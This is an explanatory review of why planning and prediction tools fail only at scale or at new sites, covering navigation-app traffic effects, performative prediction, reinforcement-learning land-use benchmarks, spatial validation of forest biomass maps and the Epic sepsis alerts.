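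Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, tested models on real prompts labeled as toxic in a dataset. They forecast the highest probability that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word, and the forecast was too low for all eleven models. The test and deployment prompts came from the same collection, so a change in the kind of prompt did not cause the error.

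A forecast can fail badly when the test happens to lack a rare but dangerous kind of input. In an experiment designed to have this problem, the most dangerous prompts made up 0.32% of the total. By the first formula above, a test of 44 prompts has an 87% chance of containing none of them, while a deployment of 891 has a 94% chance of containing at least one. If the common prompts carry little information about the dangerous ones, no method can forecast the danger from the common prompts alone.

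Schwarzer and Niekum also tested a simulated agent that had to cross a grid without entering traps, which is closer to route planning. They then trained the agent and the language model so that their worst failures followed the forecast line more closely, which cut the squared forecast error by factors of 14 to 60. This can work when the danger comes from the software's own behaviour. A transport office can't use training to change a road junction, but it can borrow the idea of measuring near misses. If it records how many seconds each bus had to spare, not only which buses were late, it will learn more from a pilot in which every bus arrived on time.

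### Harms that scale creates

No number of small tests will reveal a harm that depends on how many people use the tool. Suppose 1,000 drivers commute every morning on a main road that always takes 30 minutes. A residential side street takes

$$10 + \frac{x}{20}\ \text{minutes}$$

when $x$ cars use it. The first driver whom a navigation app sends down the side street takes just over 10 minutes and saves almost 20. If 20 drivers try the app, each takes 11 minutes and saves 19, and the result will be the same on every day of the trial.

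Drivers will keep switching as long as the side street is quicker. They stop at 400 cars, when the side street also takes 30 minutes and nobody saves any time.

| Cars on the side street | Minutes each takes | Minutes saved by all drivers together | Minutes of delay that one more car causes the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 11 | 380 | 1 |
| 100 | 15 | 1,500 | 5 |
| 200 | 20 | 2,000 | 10 |
| 300 | 25 | 1,500 | 15 |
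| 400 | 30 | 0 | 20 |

Total driving time is lowest with 200 cars on the side street. Beyond that, each driver who switches still saves time but delays the others by more. At 300 cars, the next driver saves 5 minutes and delays the drivers already there by a total of 15 minutes. Traffic engineers call the outcome with 400 cars the user equilibrium and the one with 200 the system optimum. *Transportation Network Analysis* (Boyles, Lownes and Unnikrishnan, 2025) covers both in detail.

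At 400 cars, the drivers are no worse off than before the app, but the people who live on the side street are, and neither sum includes their loss. This loss is an externality, a harm to people who had no part in the decision. Even at the system optimum, 200 cars pass their homes. If a planner decided that the noise, fumes and danger from each car were as bad as $c$ minutes of driving, the best number of cars would be $10(20 - c)$. At $c = 10$, that would be 100 cars, and at $c = 20$ or more, the street would stay closed to through traffic.

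The pattern also appears in models of real roads. *Integration of Information Patterns in the Modeling and Design of Mobility Management Services* (Keimer, Laurent-Brouty et al., 2017) simulated Interstate 210 near Los Angeles and two parallel city roads. In the simulation, travel times on the three routes evened out when about 17% of drivers used the app, and the city roads took on traffic they were not designed to carry.

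In other models, the drivers are worse off too. Toso, Frasca and Kibangou (2023), in *Potential detrimental effects of real-time route recommendations in traffic networks*, modelled two routes that each admit a limited number of cars. When many drivers use an app and follow its recommendations closely, more of them may head for one route than that route can admit. A queue then builds up at the entrance, although the two routes together have room for everyone. Other shared resources can run short in the same way. For example, a robotaxi company may have too few remote staff when many of its cars need help at once.

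### Predictions that change the data

An app that forecasts travel times from past records has a further difficulty, because its forecasts change the traffic and therefore the next set of records. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call such predictions performative. A crime forecast similarly changes where the police patrol. The patrols may deter crime there, so a model trained on the new records could send them elsewhere.

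Suppose all 1,000 drivers follow the app. It forecasts each day's travel time on the side street from the previous day's travel time. On Monday it forecasts 10 minutes, so everyone takes the street and the trip lasts 60 minutes. On Tuesday it forecasts 60 minutes, so the street stays empty and a trip would take only 10. On Wednesday everyone returns. Every forecast is wrong by 50 minutes, and more data of this kind will not help. Perdomo and colleagues give an abstract version of this case, in which retraining makes the model alternate between two predictions forever.

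Real drivers react less uniformly. Let the number of cars on the side street be $400 + k(30 - t)$, where $t$ is the forecast in minutes and $k$ is the number of drivers who change route for each minute of difference. The actual travel time is then

$$30 + \frac{k}{20}(30 - t)$$

With $k = 10$, a forecast of 10 minutes leads to actual times of 40, 25 and then 32.5 minutes, and the times settle at 30. With $k = 30$, a forecast of 28 minutes leads to 33, 25.5 and then 36.75, and the swings grow until the street is full one day and empty the next. Since $k$ rises with the number of users, an app that was stable in a trial could become unstable when its user base triples.

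Perdomo and colleagues prove a general result of this kind. They describe retraining as

$$\theta_{t+1} = \arg\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{Z\sim D(\theta_t)}\,\ell(Z;\theta)$$

where $\theta_t$ is the current model, $D(\theta_t)$ is the distribution of data that results from using it, and $\ell$ is the loss, the measure of error that training minimises. Retraining settles on a stable model if $\varepsilon < \gamma/\beta$. Here $\varepsilon$ limits how strongly the data respond to a change in the model, $\gamma$ is the minimum curvature of the loss, and $\beta$ limits how abruptly its slope can change. If the data respond too strongly, retraining may never settle.

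A model can be stable and still cause harm. If the app forecasts 30 minutes for the side street, 400 cars take it and the trip lasts exactly 30 minutes. The forecast is perfect, so retraining would leave it unchanged, but the drivers gain nothing and the residents have the heaviest traffic in the table. In *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, Perdomo (2025) proves that social events can always be predicted accurately, no matter how the predictions affect them, but that such predictions are often undesirable. A company that monitored only forecast accuracy after launch could therefore miss the harm even at full scale.

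According to the review *Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (2023), a company whose reach gives it a great deal of influence may also score well by steering people towards the behaviour that suits it, while one with little influence can only learn to predict them better.

### Many institutions with one model

Scale can also cause harm when many institutions use the same tool. Suppose five aid agencies each use software that wrongly turns away 10% of eligible families, and every family applies to all five. If the agencies' errors are independent, all five will reject about one eligible family in 100,000. If they share one model and the same data, all five will reject the same 10%, or 10,000 families in 100,000. Each agency's own test would show a 10% error rate in both cases.

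Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan formalised this concern in 2021. As *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) summarises it, a shared scoring rule may look best to each institution and still leave society worse off than several less precise but independent judgements would, because the institutions' failures coincide.

There is less evidence that this happens on a large scale. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) examined records from pymetrics, a company whose software screens job applicants. Some employers shared a model, but the effects were limited because very few applicants applied to two employers that used the same one. The five-agency example assumes that every family applies to all five agencies, which removes this protection. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) now doubt that using a single algorithm raises the risk of people being shut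 out everywhere, although Raghavan helped to formalise the original concern.

The question hardly arises for school buses, since a family deals with one district. It matters more for aid or housing, where people turned away by one office normally try another.

### Harms that nobody measured

In the two-school plan, the child in a wheelchair cannot board on the first morning. This harm is certain and does not depend on the number of users. A laboratory test cannot detect it because no child takes part, and a pilot will also miss it if the district records only arrival times.

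*Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (Selbst, boyd and colleagues, 2019) explains how designers come to overlook such things. Programmers simplify a problem by leaving out its setting, which makes their work manageable but can remove what matters most to the people affected. The paper describes five "traps" of this kind in work on fairness in machine learning. Its main example is software that estimates whether a defendant awaiting trial will miss a court hearing.

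The framing trap is to test the software alone when the outcome depends on a larger system. A developer might guarantee that the scores treat racial groups almost equally if judges apply certain thresholds. But judges don't always follow the scores, and the guarantee fails if they depart from them more often for one group. A test of a bus plan has the same weakness if it assumes that drivers and dispatchers will follow the plan exactly.

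The portability trap is the mistake of moving a tool to a setting with different habits or needs. Selbst and colleagues give the example of generators and light bulbs that French engineers developed for West Africa. The engineers had not considered how villagers might share a generator or pay for electricity, and the equipment failed. Even two courts in the same country may have different concerns about fairness.

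The formalism trap is treating a formula as the whole meaning of a word such as "fair". Firing an employee because of race is illegal, while firing the same person for another reason may be legal, so a measure based only on outcomes cannot distinguish the two. A 45-minute limit on every bus ride similarly omits whether families had a chance to object.

The ripple effect trap is to overlook how a tool changes the behaviour of the people around it. When two similar hospitals introduced CT scanners, the machines became part of an existing struggle over authority between radiologists and technicians. Defendants may also answer a questionnaire less honestly once they know it affects their release. These effects overlap with the harms of scale because both depend on how people react.

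The last of the five, the solutionism trap, is assuming that the answer must be software. To keep fewer people in jail before trial, a court could release people charged with non-violent offences by default, without scoring them. A district that wants shorter rides might do better to hire two more drivers.

Selbst and colleagues support these points with reasoning and well-chosen cases. Their paper is a good guide to where a test may have gaps, but it does not measure how often each trap leads to harm.

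### Do such harms appear only in wide use?

The word "only" in this section's title is usually too strong. Developers can forecast some rare harms from near misses, provided the test includes the dangerous kinds of case. They can also simulate many of the harms that come from wide use. The side-street calculation takes a few lines, and researchers have run much more detailed versions for whole cities at different adoption rates. A simulation's weak point is its assumption about how people react, such as the value of $k$ above.

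Developers can often find an unmeasured harm just by asking. The parents of the child in the wheelchair could have told the district about the problem before anyone ran the software. Selbst and colleagues advise designers to work with advocacy groups, social scientists or the affected people themselves. They also note that researchers have already documented many common ripple effects, including power struggles over new technology and attempts to game a score, and that a pilot may show whether judges will follow the software's recommendations. A developer who says such a harm emerged only in the field may not have asked anyone beforehand.

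However, some conflicts may not exist until particular people face a particular plan. In *Misabstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*, De Troya, Kernahan and colleagues (2025) describe harm as emerging from the interaction of technical, social and institutional factors. They argue that people continually negotiate and dispute which context is relevant, so designers cannot list it once and for all. Parents who all agree that buses should be efficient may disagree when the software must place a stop outside one family's home or another's. An earlier survey about efficiency would not have uncovered that dispute, because it did not yet exist.

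This is a good argument against relying on general questions, but it does not show that a tool must be in use before the conflict appears. If a district publishes a draft with named streets and pickup times, many of the objections will come in before the new routes start. De Troya and colleagues' own case study supports this. They examined the tender for a system that would recommend jobs to people using public employment services, and found important omissions in the written requirements alone.

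Some conflicts will still appear only after launch. Selbst and colleagues imagine a town that adopts risk scores to release more defendants, then elects a government that uses the same scores to keep people in jail. A family may also accept a 6:10 pickup on paper and discover in January that a six-year-old cannot manage it. Consultation before launch cannot settle such cases, so people also need a way to get the plan changed once it is running.

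## Simulation and benchmark studies of city and traffic planning

No city can build the same district several times to find out which layout works best, so researchers who develop land-use software test it on maps and score its plans with formulas. Traffic researchers similarly cannot make every driver in a city follow a navigation app one morning and none the next.

### How software learns to lay out a district

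In reinforcement learning, software makes a series of choices and learns which ones lead to higher numerical rewards. In *Spatial planning of urban communities via deep reinforcement learning*, Zheng, Lin and colleagues (2023) used this method to redesign two neighbourhoods in Beijing, Huilongguan and Dahongmen, each about four square kilometres. They kept the existing roads and housing and treated most of the other land as vacant.

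The state is what the software knows before each choice: the map as it stands and the type of facility to place next. The action is the choice of a location beside a junction on the edge of some vacant land. Fixed rules then set the size and shape of the plot, and the map changes accordingly. The software places hospitals first, then schools, and works through a fixed list until it has assigned all the land. Only then does it receive the reward:

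$$r = \alpha \times \text{Service} + \text{Ecology}$$

Service measures how many of five kinds of facility residents can reach within 15 minutes on foot or by bicycle, which in practice means within 500 metres of their block. Ecology measures how well parks and other green space cover the district, and $\alpha$ is a weight that the planner chooses. A plan with 100 steps and 4,000 options at each step has $4{,}000^{100}$ possible sequences, too many to check, so the software learned from more than a million complete plans over about 48 hours.

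In Huilongguan, the model scored 0.71 for service and 0.73 for ecology, while a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly recombines the best plans found so far, scored 0.57 and 0.63. Zheng and colleagues also gave the task to eight professional planners, and the model outscored all of them on both measures in both neighbourhoods. In Dahongmen, it scored 13.6% higher than the best planner on service and 15.4% higher on ecology. Tsinghua University credited the model with "super-human level performance" in its announcement, *Tsinghua team reach milestone in intelligent urban planning*.

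That description fits the two measures, on which the software had trained far more than any planner could, but it fits the plans as a whole less well. Zheng and colleagues showed 100 designers ten pairs of plans, each with one plan by human designers and one made with the software, without revealing which was which. For Huilongguan, the software's plan won as many as 85 votes in one pair. For Dahongmen, the most uneven split was 57 to 43, so the designers as a group showed little preference for either plan.

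In most experiments, the researchers also left out hundreds of practical rules, such as the rule that a school site must be wide enough for a playground. They propose adding such rules by blocking the choices that would break them, and report that this can work without lowering the scores. They acknowledge that real planning must also deal with land ownership, public rights of way, segregation and gentrification. A rule against gentrification will be harder to add than one about playground space, because no single choice causes gentrification.

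### Wider scores in three cities

Yong, Wang and Sun (2026), in *Intelli-Planner*, tried to include more of what people want from a district. They combined reinforcement learning with GPT-3.5 Turbo, an old OpenAI language model, and tested the system on parts of Beijing, Chicago and Madrid with 34, 52 and 57 areas that needed a land use. The language model reads data about the population and a request such as "a green community", then sets a target share for each land use. It also suggests uses for each area, and the reinforcement learner becomes more likely to try them.

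The total score is the equally weighted sum of service, ecology, economy, equity and satisfaction. Compared with the existing districts, the tool raised the total by 45% in Beijing, 32% in Chicago and 27% in Madrid. It beat the best competing method by only 1.6 to 5.4%.

The existing districts are a weak standard of comparison. Yong and colleagues also assigned land uses at random, and the random plans outscored the real district in all three cities. In Madrid, random assignment achieved 42% of the tool's improvement. The researchers suggest this is because planners drew up the original layouts decades ago for other goals. That may be right, but the score could also leave out much of what makes a district work. Either way, a large gain over the existing layout is poor evidence that residents would be better off.

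The equity score shows how much can depend on a formula. It concerns schools and hospitals:

$$\text{Equity} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{j} e^{-(\max_i d_{ij} - \min_i d_{ij})/800}$$

Here $d_{ij}$ is the distance in metres from residential area $i$ to the nearest facility of type $j$. If every home is 2 kilometres from the nearest school and hospital, the gap between the best- and worst-served homes is zero, so equity is a perfect 1. If the distances range from 100 to 900 metres, everyone lives closer, but equity drops to 0.37. The first layout would get a lower service score, so the tool would not necessarily choose it. But the equity score does not include rent or income, so a district could score well on it after its poorer residents had left.

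Language models also take the place of residents in measuring satisfaction. They play a resident, a developer and a government official, and rate each type of land use from "poor" to "excellent". Yong and colleagues checked that these ratings were fairly stable, which is useful, but stable ratings can still be wrong about what real residents want.

### A benchmark with 5,670 planning problems

Three districts are too few to show how reliably a tool works. In *CityPlanner*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a much larger test from OpenStreetMap, a public map that volunteers maintain. They selected 1,890 map tiles, each roughly three kilometres across, from Chinese cities and set three tasks for each tile: assigning land uses, adding roads and placing charging stations. They used four-fifths of the 5,670 problems for training and the rest for testing.

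Their tool is a language-model agent that reads the files for a problem, writes a plan, runs a program that scores it and then revises the plan. For land use, the score is

$$S = 0.6R + 0.3A - 0.2\rho - V$$

where $R$ is how well the plan matches the required mix of land uses, $A$ is the share of demand it serves, $\rho$ is a cost ratio and $V$ is a penalty for broken rules.

The clearest gain was in producing plans that obeyed the constraints. The untrained language model did this in 15 to 23% of cases, depending on the task, and the finished agent did it in all cases. In a separate comparison, the language model DeepSeek produced valid plans less than 30% of the time when it could only write text, but at least 95% of the time when it could also inspect files and run the scoring program.

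The gain in plan quality is less certain. Zhang and colleagues compared the agent with other methods on small, medium and large versions of each task, and report that it scored best in eight of the nine settings. Its lead in those eight was never more than 0.018 points, and the scores often varied by more than that between runs. In the ninth setting, small road problems, the agent scored 0.609 and an established search method scored 0.717.

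The land-use formula also allows some troubling trade-offs. A plan that stops serving 10% of demand loses 0.03 points, and it recovers them if its cost ratio falls by 0.15. The score is the same whether that 10% comes from a rich neighbourhood or a poor one. Zhang and colleagues left out demographic profiles and land-ownership records for a good reason, to protect privacy, but without them nobody can use the benchmark's own data to check whether a plan's burden is unequal.

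### Rebuilding two station areas in Shanghai

Yang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Transit-Oriented Land Use Planning Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, applied a similar method to land that people already use intensively. They redesigned the areas around two Shanghai metro stations, Xintiandi in the centre and Jinjing Road further out. For each parcel, the software chose a land use and a floor area ratio (the buildings' total floor area divided by the parcel's area).

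In the reward, building density near the station has a weight of 0.5, predicted metro use 0.25, avoiding demolition and construction 0.2, and the mix of land uses 0.05. Within the density term, offices count about three times as much as homes.

At Xintiandi, the software scored 1.04, while the best competing method, an adaptive genetic algorithm, scored 0.58. At Jinjing Road, the scores were 0.55 and 0.35. The existing layout at Xintiandi scored only 0.18, but that total leaves out the term for avoiding building work, and the existing layout requires none.

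Much of the software's lead depended on the weights. Density alone supplied 82% of the software's score at Xintiandi. Yang and colleagues asked 19 people with backgrounds in transport and land-use planning to set the weights, and the panel gave density less than half its original weight there. The lead over the genetic algorithm then fell from 78% to 13% at Xintiandi and from 59% to 24% at Jinjing Road.

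The predictions of metro use are also rough. The researchers trained a model on 337 Shanghai stations, and its predictions for stations left out of training had a 0.59 correlation with actual ridership. Its typical error was about 15,600 passenger trips a day. Because the software searches for layouts with high predicted ridership, it tends to pick ones whose ridership the model overestimates, a problem known as the optimizer's curse. The densest layouts may also be unlike any station in the data.

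The software's plan for Xintiandi would replace the homes beside the metro station with offices and shops and move housing towards the edge. Yang and colleagues regard this as an improvement because it brings jobs closer to the metro. When they raised the weight on housing density about fivefold, housing density near the station tripled and office density fell by 77%. The original plan's treatment of housing therefore depended largely on a weight the researchers had chosen.

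They also tested the software when it had to leave the area's historic *shikumen* buildings alone. The score at Xintiandi fell from 1.04 to 0.69, so about a third of the original score had depended on being free to redevelop those parcels. The constrained plan still scored higher than the genetic algorithm's unconstrained plan.

### What the rewards leave out

Yang and colleagues state that their reward does not measure affordability, tenure security (how safe residents are from losing their homes) or displacement risk. Its term for avoiding building work measures only physical volume. The reward also omits compensation for displaced residents, which the researchers note may exceed the cost of construction. The other land-use studies have comparable gaps.

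| Study | Included in the score | Left out |
|---|---|---|
| Zheng and colleagues | access to services, green space | land ownership, rights of way, segregation, gentrification |
| Yong and colleagues | access to services, green space, commercial land, equal distance to schools and hospitals, simulated opinions | rents, building costs, the views of actual residents |
| Zhang and colleagues, land-use task | required land uses, demand served, cost | who lives on the land and who owns it |
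| Yang and colleagues | density, mix of uses, predicted metro use, volume of building work | affordability, tenure security, displacement, compensation, pedestrian comfort |

The researchers themselves list several of these omissions as limitations. If a city adopted such a plan and tenants had to leave, the harm would have been foreseeable.

People can also notice omissions by looking at a draft. When the Shanghai panel reviewed the plan for Xintiandi, some members said it ignored the area's history and resembled a generic station development. Others worried that dense office blocks would make the streets hotter and less shaded. The panel consisted mainly of researchers, students and practitioners. People who live beside the station might have asked where they were supposed to go.

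All four studies also planned each district separately, which hides any effect of wide adoption. An office cluster at one station may fill up with tenants from elsewhere in the city. If planners built such clusters at every station, the clusters would compete for the same tenants, and some might stay half empty. The Shanghai ridership model cannot show this, because it predicts each station's passengers only from the buildings around that station.

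### Navigation apps in three Italian cities

Traffic simulations are better suited to studying effects of scale, because they can put thousands of users on the same roads. In *The Traffic Concentration Effects of Urban Navigation Services*, Cornacchia, Pedreschi and colleagues (2026) simulated the morning peak in Florence, Milan and Rome. They used GPS records from private vehicles to estimate where people travel, and requested routes from six services by Bing, Google, Mapbox and TomTom. One of TomTom's services, eco-routing, balances travel time against fuel consumption.

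The researchers raised the share of drivers who followed a service from 0 to 100% in steps of 10. At each step, they ran the simulation ten times, each with a different random choice of followers, and they repeated everything for light and heavy traffic. They measured carbon dioxide emissions and route diversity, the number of road segments that at least one vehicle used.

Route diversity rose by about 1% at most at first, then fell once adoption passed roughly 25 to 50%, depending on the city and the service. Compared with no adoption, full adoption reduced route diversity by 12 to 14% in Florence, 4 to 7% in Milan and 10 to 14% in Rome. Traffic moved towards highways and other major roads, which make up about 6% of the network. In Florence, these roads' share of emissions doubled from 18% to 36%.

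In light traffic, the services mostly reduced emissions, by up to 11% in Milan, although three of them slightly increased emissions in Rome at full adoption. In heavy traffic, the first users clearly reduced emissions in every city, but the effect of additional users varied. In Florence, the reduction was greatest at 70 to 80% adoption and then shrank. In Milan, emissions kept falling until full adoption with Google's and TomTom's services, for a reduction of 19 to 22%, while the reductions from Bing and Mapbox peaked at about 12% and then declined. Rome was the only city where any service raised emissions above the level without navigation apps.

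| Service in Rome, heavy traffic | Adoption rate with the lowest emissions | Increase over no adoption, beyond a threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Bing Maps | 20% | 9.1% |
| Mapbox | 40% | 4.6% |
| Google Maps | 40% | 2.2% |
| TomTom Fastest | 40% | 0.5% |
| TomTom Shortest | 60% | none reported |
| TomTom Eco-routing | 70% | none reported |

Eco-routing did better than most in Rome, but its savings also shrank once adoption passed 70%. A route that saves fuel for one car may not do so when thousands of cars take it. Cornacchia and colleagues suggest that the cities differ because the roads the services prefer had carried little traffic in Milan but were already busy in Rome.

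A simplified model helps explain the cause. The researchers built a grid of identical streets and sent all the cars from one origin to one destination. As adoption rose, the cars used fewer streets, but emissions kept falling. When the researchers added a second stream of cars that crossed the first in the middle of the grid, the savings levelled off. In this model, concentrating cars on fewer streets therefore limited the savings only when the two streams interfered with each other.

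### How far to trust the traffic results

The result depends on how drivers behave without an app, which the researchers had to assume. For each driver in the control group, they multiplied the expected travel time on every road segment by a random factor between 1 and 5, then chose the quickest route using the distorted times. Two drivers making the same trip could therefore take different roads. Replacing such drivers with app users will tend to reduce route diversity, but the drop would be smaller if real drivers already follow one another along familiar roads. The findings were similar when the upper limit was 3 or 7 instead of 5, but the study did not observe drivers choosing routes without an app.

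Cornacchia and colleagues call their estimates conservative because the two groups share the same roads. If app users clog a junction, other drivers wait there too, so comparing the groups understates the app's effect. This matters less for the citywide totals, since comparing a city at 0% with the same city at 100% already includes the delays that drivers cause each other.

The simulated services did not react to the simulated traffic because the researchers requested routes for future dates. The services therefore relied on typical conditions and kept recommending a road after it had filled up. Cornacchia and colleagues expect that feedback between drivers and services would make the concentration worse, and that their results are probably underestimates. However, an app with live data may reduce the concentration by steering drivers away from a jam, or it may send them all to the same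 alternative, as in the two-road calculation. The study cannot show which effect is stronger.

Even so, the simulation made it possible to study adoption levels that would be very hard to test on real roads. An experiment such as Google's in ten cities involves real drivers, but no company can make a whole city follow its app or stop everyone from using one. Simulating the range from no adoption to full adoption made it possible to find a harm that appears only at scale without exposing anyone to it. A test that stopped at 20% adoption would have found lower emissions for every service in Rome and missed the later increase.

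The choice of outcome mattered just as much. If the researchers had counted only the minutes each app user saved, they would have missed the rise in emissions and the concentration of traffic. They did not count crashes or examine whether the services avoid certain neighbourhoods, though they suggest both for future work. Their totals by road type could also hide a few residential streets that became much busier while traffic as a whole moved to the main roads. Towns have complained about such streets, and a simulation can be used to test those complaints only if researchers examine the streets individually.

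## Retests of finished models at new sites

Researchers retest a finished model by comparing its predictions, with the model unchanged, to records from a place or period not used to build it. Statisticians call this external validation. It can show whether the predictions hold in a place the model's developers never studied, which a simulation cannot.

Retests matter for planning because many plans rely on predictions. A conservation agency may use a map of forest carbon to decide which areas to protect, and a hospital may use a risk score to decide which patient a nurse sees first. A retest measures how much accuracy the model loses at the new site, but it seldom shows what happens to people once staff act on the predictions, because the records usually come from a time when nobody was doing so.

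### Why neighbouring places make an easy test

Developers usually test a model on part of their own data first. In tenfold cross-validation, they divide the records at random into ten parts, build the model on nine and test it on the tenth, repeating until they have tested on every part. The method works well if the records are independent, but records of places on a map rarely are, because nearby places tend to have similar soil, streets and residents.

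Suppose a district has measured how long buses spend at nine stops in three towns along one road. Town B is 10 kilometres beyond town A, and town C is 20 kilometres beyond town B. Stops within a town are a few hundred metres apart. A simple model predicts the time at any stop by copying the time from the nearest stop in its data.

| Town | Seconds at its three stops | Model's error, one stop held out | Model's average error, whole town held out | Average error of using the other towns' average |
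|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30, 32, 34 | 2 | 28 | 22 |
| B | 60, 62, 64 | 2 | 28 | 23 |
| C | 44, 46, 48 | 2 | 18 | 2 |

If the district holds out one stop, the model copies a neighbouring stop in the same town and is wrong by 2 seconds. The average error rises to about 25 seconds if the district holds out a whole town, because the model then copies from the next town. Using the average of the other two towns would have given an error of about 16 seconds, so the model is less accurate in a new town than that simple average.

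A district adding a stop in town A should expect the 2-second error, but one extending its service to a fourth town should expect an error closer to 25 seconds.

### Forest maps in central Africa

Researchers map the biomass of tropical forests, roughly the weight of the living trees, by measuring it in some places and training a model to predict it elsewhere from satellite images and climate data. *Uncertainty in the spatial distribution of tropical forest biomass* (Mitchard, Saatchi and colleagues, 2013) compares two such maps that national and regional programmes were already using to help reduce emissions from deforestation. Both models had good test statistics, but their maps show opposite regional patterns in central Africa.

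Ploton, Mortier and colleagues (2020), in *Spatial validation reveals poor predictive performance of large-scale ecological mapping models*, suspected that the usual test was flawed. They took inventories from 113 logging concessions in five countries, covering 11.8 million trees. After removing unsuitable areas, they had 28,225 one-kilometre squares. They trained a random forest, which averages many decision trees, on 36 satellite and environmental variables. They then tested it with ordinary tenfold cross-validation and with spatial cross-validation, in which they grouped the squares into 44 geographic clusters and held out one whole cluster at a time.

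| Test | $R^2$ | Typical error, tonnes per hectare |
|---|---|---|
| Random tenths held out | 0.53 | 56.5 |
| Geographic clusters held out | 0.14 | 77.5 |
| No model, average biomass predicted everywhere | – | 82 |

Here $R^2$ is the squared correlation between predicted and measured biomass, so 1 means a perfect linear relationship and 0 means none. The model accounted for more than half of the variation in the random test, but in the spatial test its error was only about 5% smaller than that from predicting the average everywhere.

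The researchers then removed all training data within a certain distance of each test square and increased that distance step by step. $R^2$ was 0.50 with no gap, fell to 0.15 at about 50 kilometres, and was almost zero beyond 100 kilometres.

A further experiment showed why. A model given only each square's coordinates did about as well as the full model. The satellite and environmental variables were also distinctive enough to locate a square to within about 25 kilometres. The full model had used them mainly to identify where each square was, and so to give it the biomass of its neighbours. A planner who used such a map to choose which forests to protect far from any plot would be doing little more than guessing.

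Ploton and colleagues discarded test squares whose conditions fell outside the range of the training data, so unfamiliar climates were not the cause. A common check for geographic patterns in a model's remaining errors also showed no problem after the random test.

The problem extends beyond trees. A global map of nematode worms had a reported $R^2$ of 0.86 with 73 predictors, and Ploton and colleagues reached 0.8 with coordinates alone. They say that maps like the earlier biomass maps may be no better than simple interpolation between the measured places, though they do not claim that the earlier maps are wrong. They also acknowledge that other ways of using the satellite data could do better.

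### Whether spatial tests are too harsh

Alexandre Wadoux and colleagues criticised spatial cross-validation in their 2021 paper *Spatial cross-validation is not the right way to evaluate map accuracy*. People judging a map normally want its average error over the whole mapped area, much of which may lie close to a measured point. A test that only checks predictions far from the model's data would then exaggerate that error. They prefer to measure a new random sample of places across the map, which gives an unbiased estimate without assuming anything about how similar neighbouring places are.

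Retesting a finished model at new sites is the best solution where someone can afford it. In central Africa it would mean sending survey teams into remote forest. The existing plots are in dense clusters with large gaps between them, so testing on a random split of those plots gives little information about a model's accuracy in the gaps. The 44-cluster test could have been stricter, since some test squares were still close enough to the training data for their biomass to be correlated.

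Newer methods try to match the test to the intended use. Carles Milà and colleagues proposed one in 2022 that holds out data so that the distances between test points and training points resemble the distances between the data and the places the map must cover. The bus example shows the effect. If three-quarters of the planned stops are in the three known towns and a quarter are in new towns, the expected error is

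$$0.75 \times 2 + 0.25 \times 25 \approx 8\ \text{seconds}$$

One of the simple tests would have overestimated this figure, and the other would have underestimated it. But nearly all the large errors are in the new towns, whose residents may get an unworkable timetable. A single accuracy score is therefore less useful to a planner than a map of where the model can be trusted. Ploton and colleagues made such a map by converting each square's distance from the nearest measurement into an expected $R^2$.

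### A sepsis model in American hospitals

Hospitals, like regions, differ in their patients, equipment and record-keeping. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and each hour of delay in treatment is associated with a 4% increase in mortality, according to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (2026). Epic, an electronic health records company, sells a model that warns staff which patients are at risk of sepsis.

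Researchers usually grade such models by the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC), which is the chance that a random patient with sepsis has a higher score than a random patient without it. Random guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect model gets 1. Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested the first version in 2021 and found an AUC of 0.63, while the developer had reported 0.76 to 0.83. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) cites several outside tests with AUCs ranging from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83, the developer's best figure.

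The first version applied the same fixed weights everywhere. The second, which Epic released in November 2022, trains on each hospital's records. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital stays in four large US health systems and found AUCs from 0.82 to 0.92. This looks like a real improvement, although the tests of the two versions did not use the same hospitals. The score also depends on how sepsis is defined.

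Even so, the second version produced many alerts, and most of them were false. This can happen to a good model when the condition is uncommon. Suppose 20 of 1,000 patients develop sepsis, and the model flags 80% of them but also 10% of everyone else. It then flags 16 patients with sepsis and 98 without, so the share of correct alerts is

$$\frac{16}{16+98} \approx 14\%$$

A model like this could have an AUC above 0.9, and a nurse would still find nothing wrong at six bedsides out of seven. The AUC does not measure the time those visits take away from other patients.

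The result also depends on whether an evaluation grades whole stays or single predictions, because the model updates its prediction throughout a patient's stay. An evaluation that uses only the highest prediction from a stay can count the whole stay as a success, even if most of the predictions were misleading. Grading every prediction separately better reflects what staff see on the screen.

Local training gives each hospital a different model, so good results at one hospital are weaker evidence of how well the next hospital's model will work. Performance varied considerably among the four health systems. The paper on the 2026 test recommends that every hospital check the model on its own patients and find a way to silence repeated alerts. Many hospitals have installed such tools without checking them on their own patients.

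None of these tests can show whether the alerts save lives. If a nurse responds to an alert and the patient gets antibiotics early, sepsis may never develop, and the records will show a false alarm. More useful alerts may therefore make the model look worse in later data. To find out whether patients benefit, researchers would need to compare wards or hospitals that use the alerts with similar ones that don't.

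### Eye screening in Thai clinics

Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the retina caused by diabetes, and it can lead to blindness. In Thailand, which had about 1,500 ophthalmologists for 4.5 million people with diabetes at the time, Google's researchers tested a model that grades photographs of the retina. *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity* used 25,326 images from the national screening programme. This was already a test in a new country, but it included only images clear enough for a diagnosis.

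For *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (2020), Beede, Baylor and colleagues then watched the system in use and interviewed nurses at eleven clinics. Previously, nurses had looked at each photograph and sent it to an ophthalmologist for review. The new system was meant to give a result immediately. However, nurses often took the photographs in rooms that were not fully dark, and the system rejected about a fifth of the images as too poor to grade. Slow internet connections also kept patients waiting. Patients without a usable image might have to see a specialist at another hospital, which for some meant a long journey and a missed day of work.

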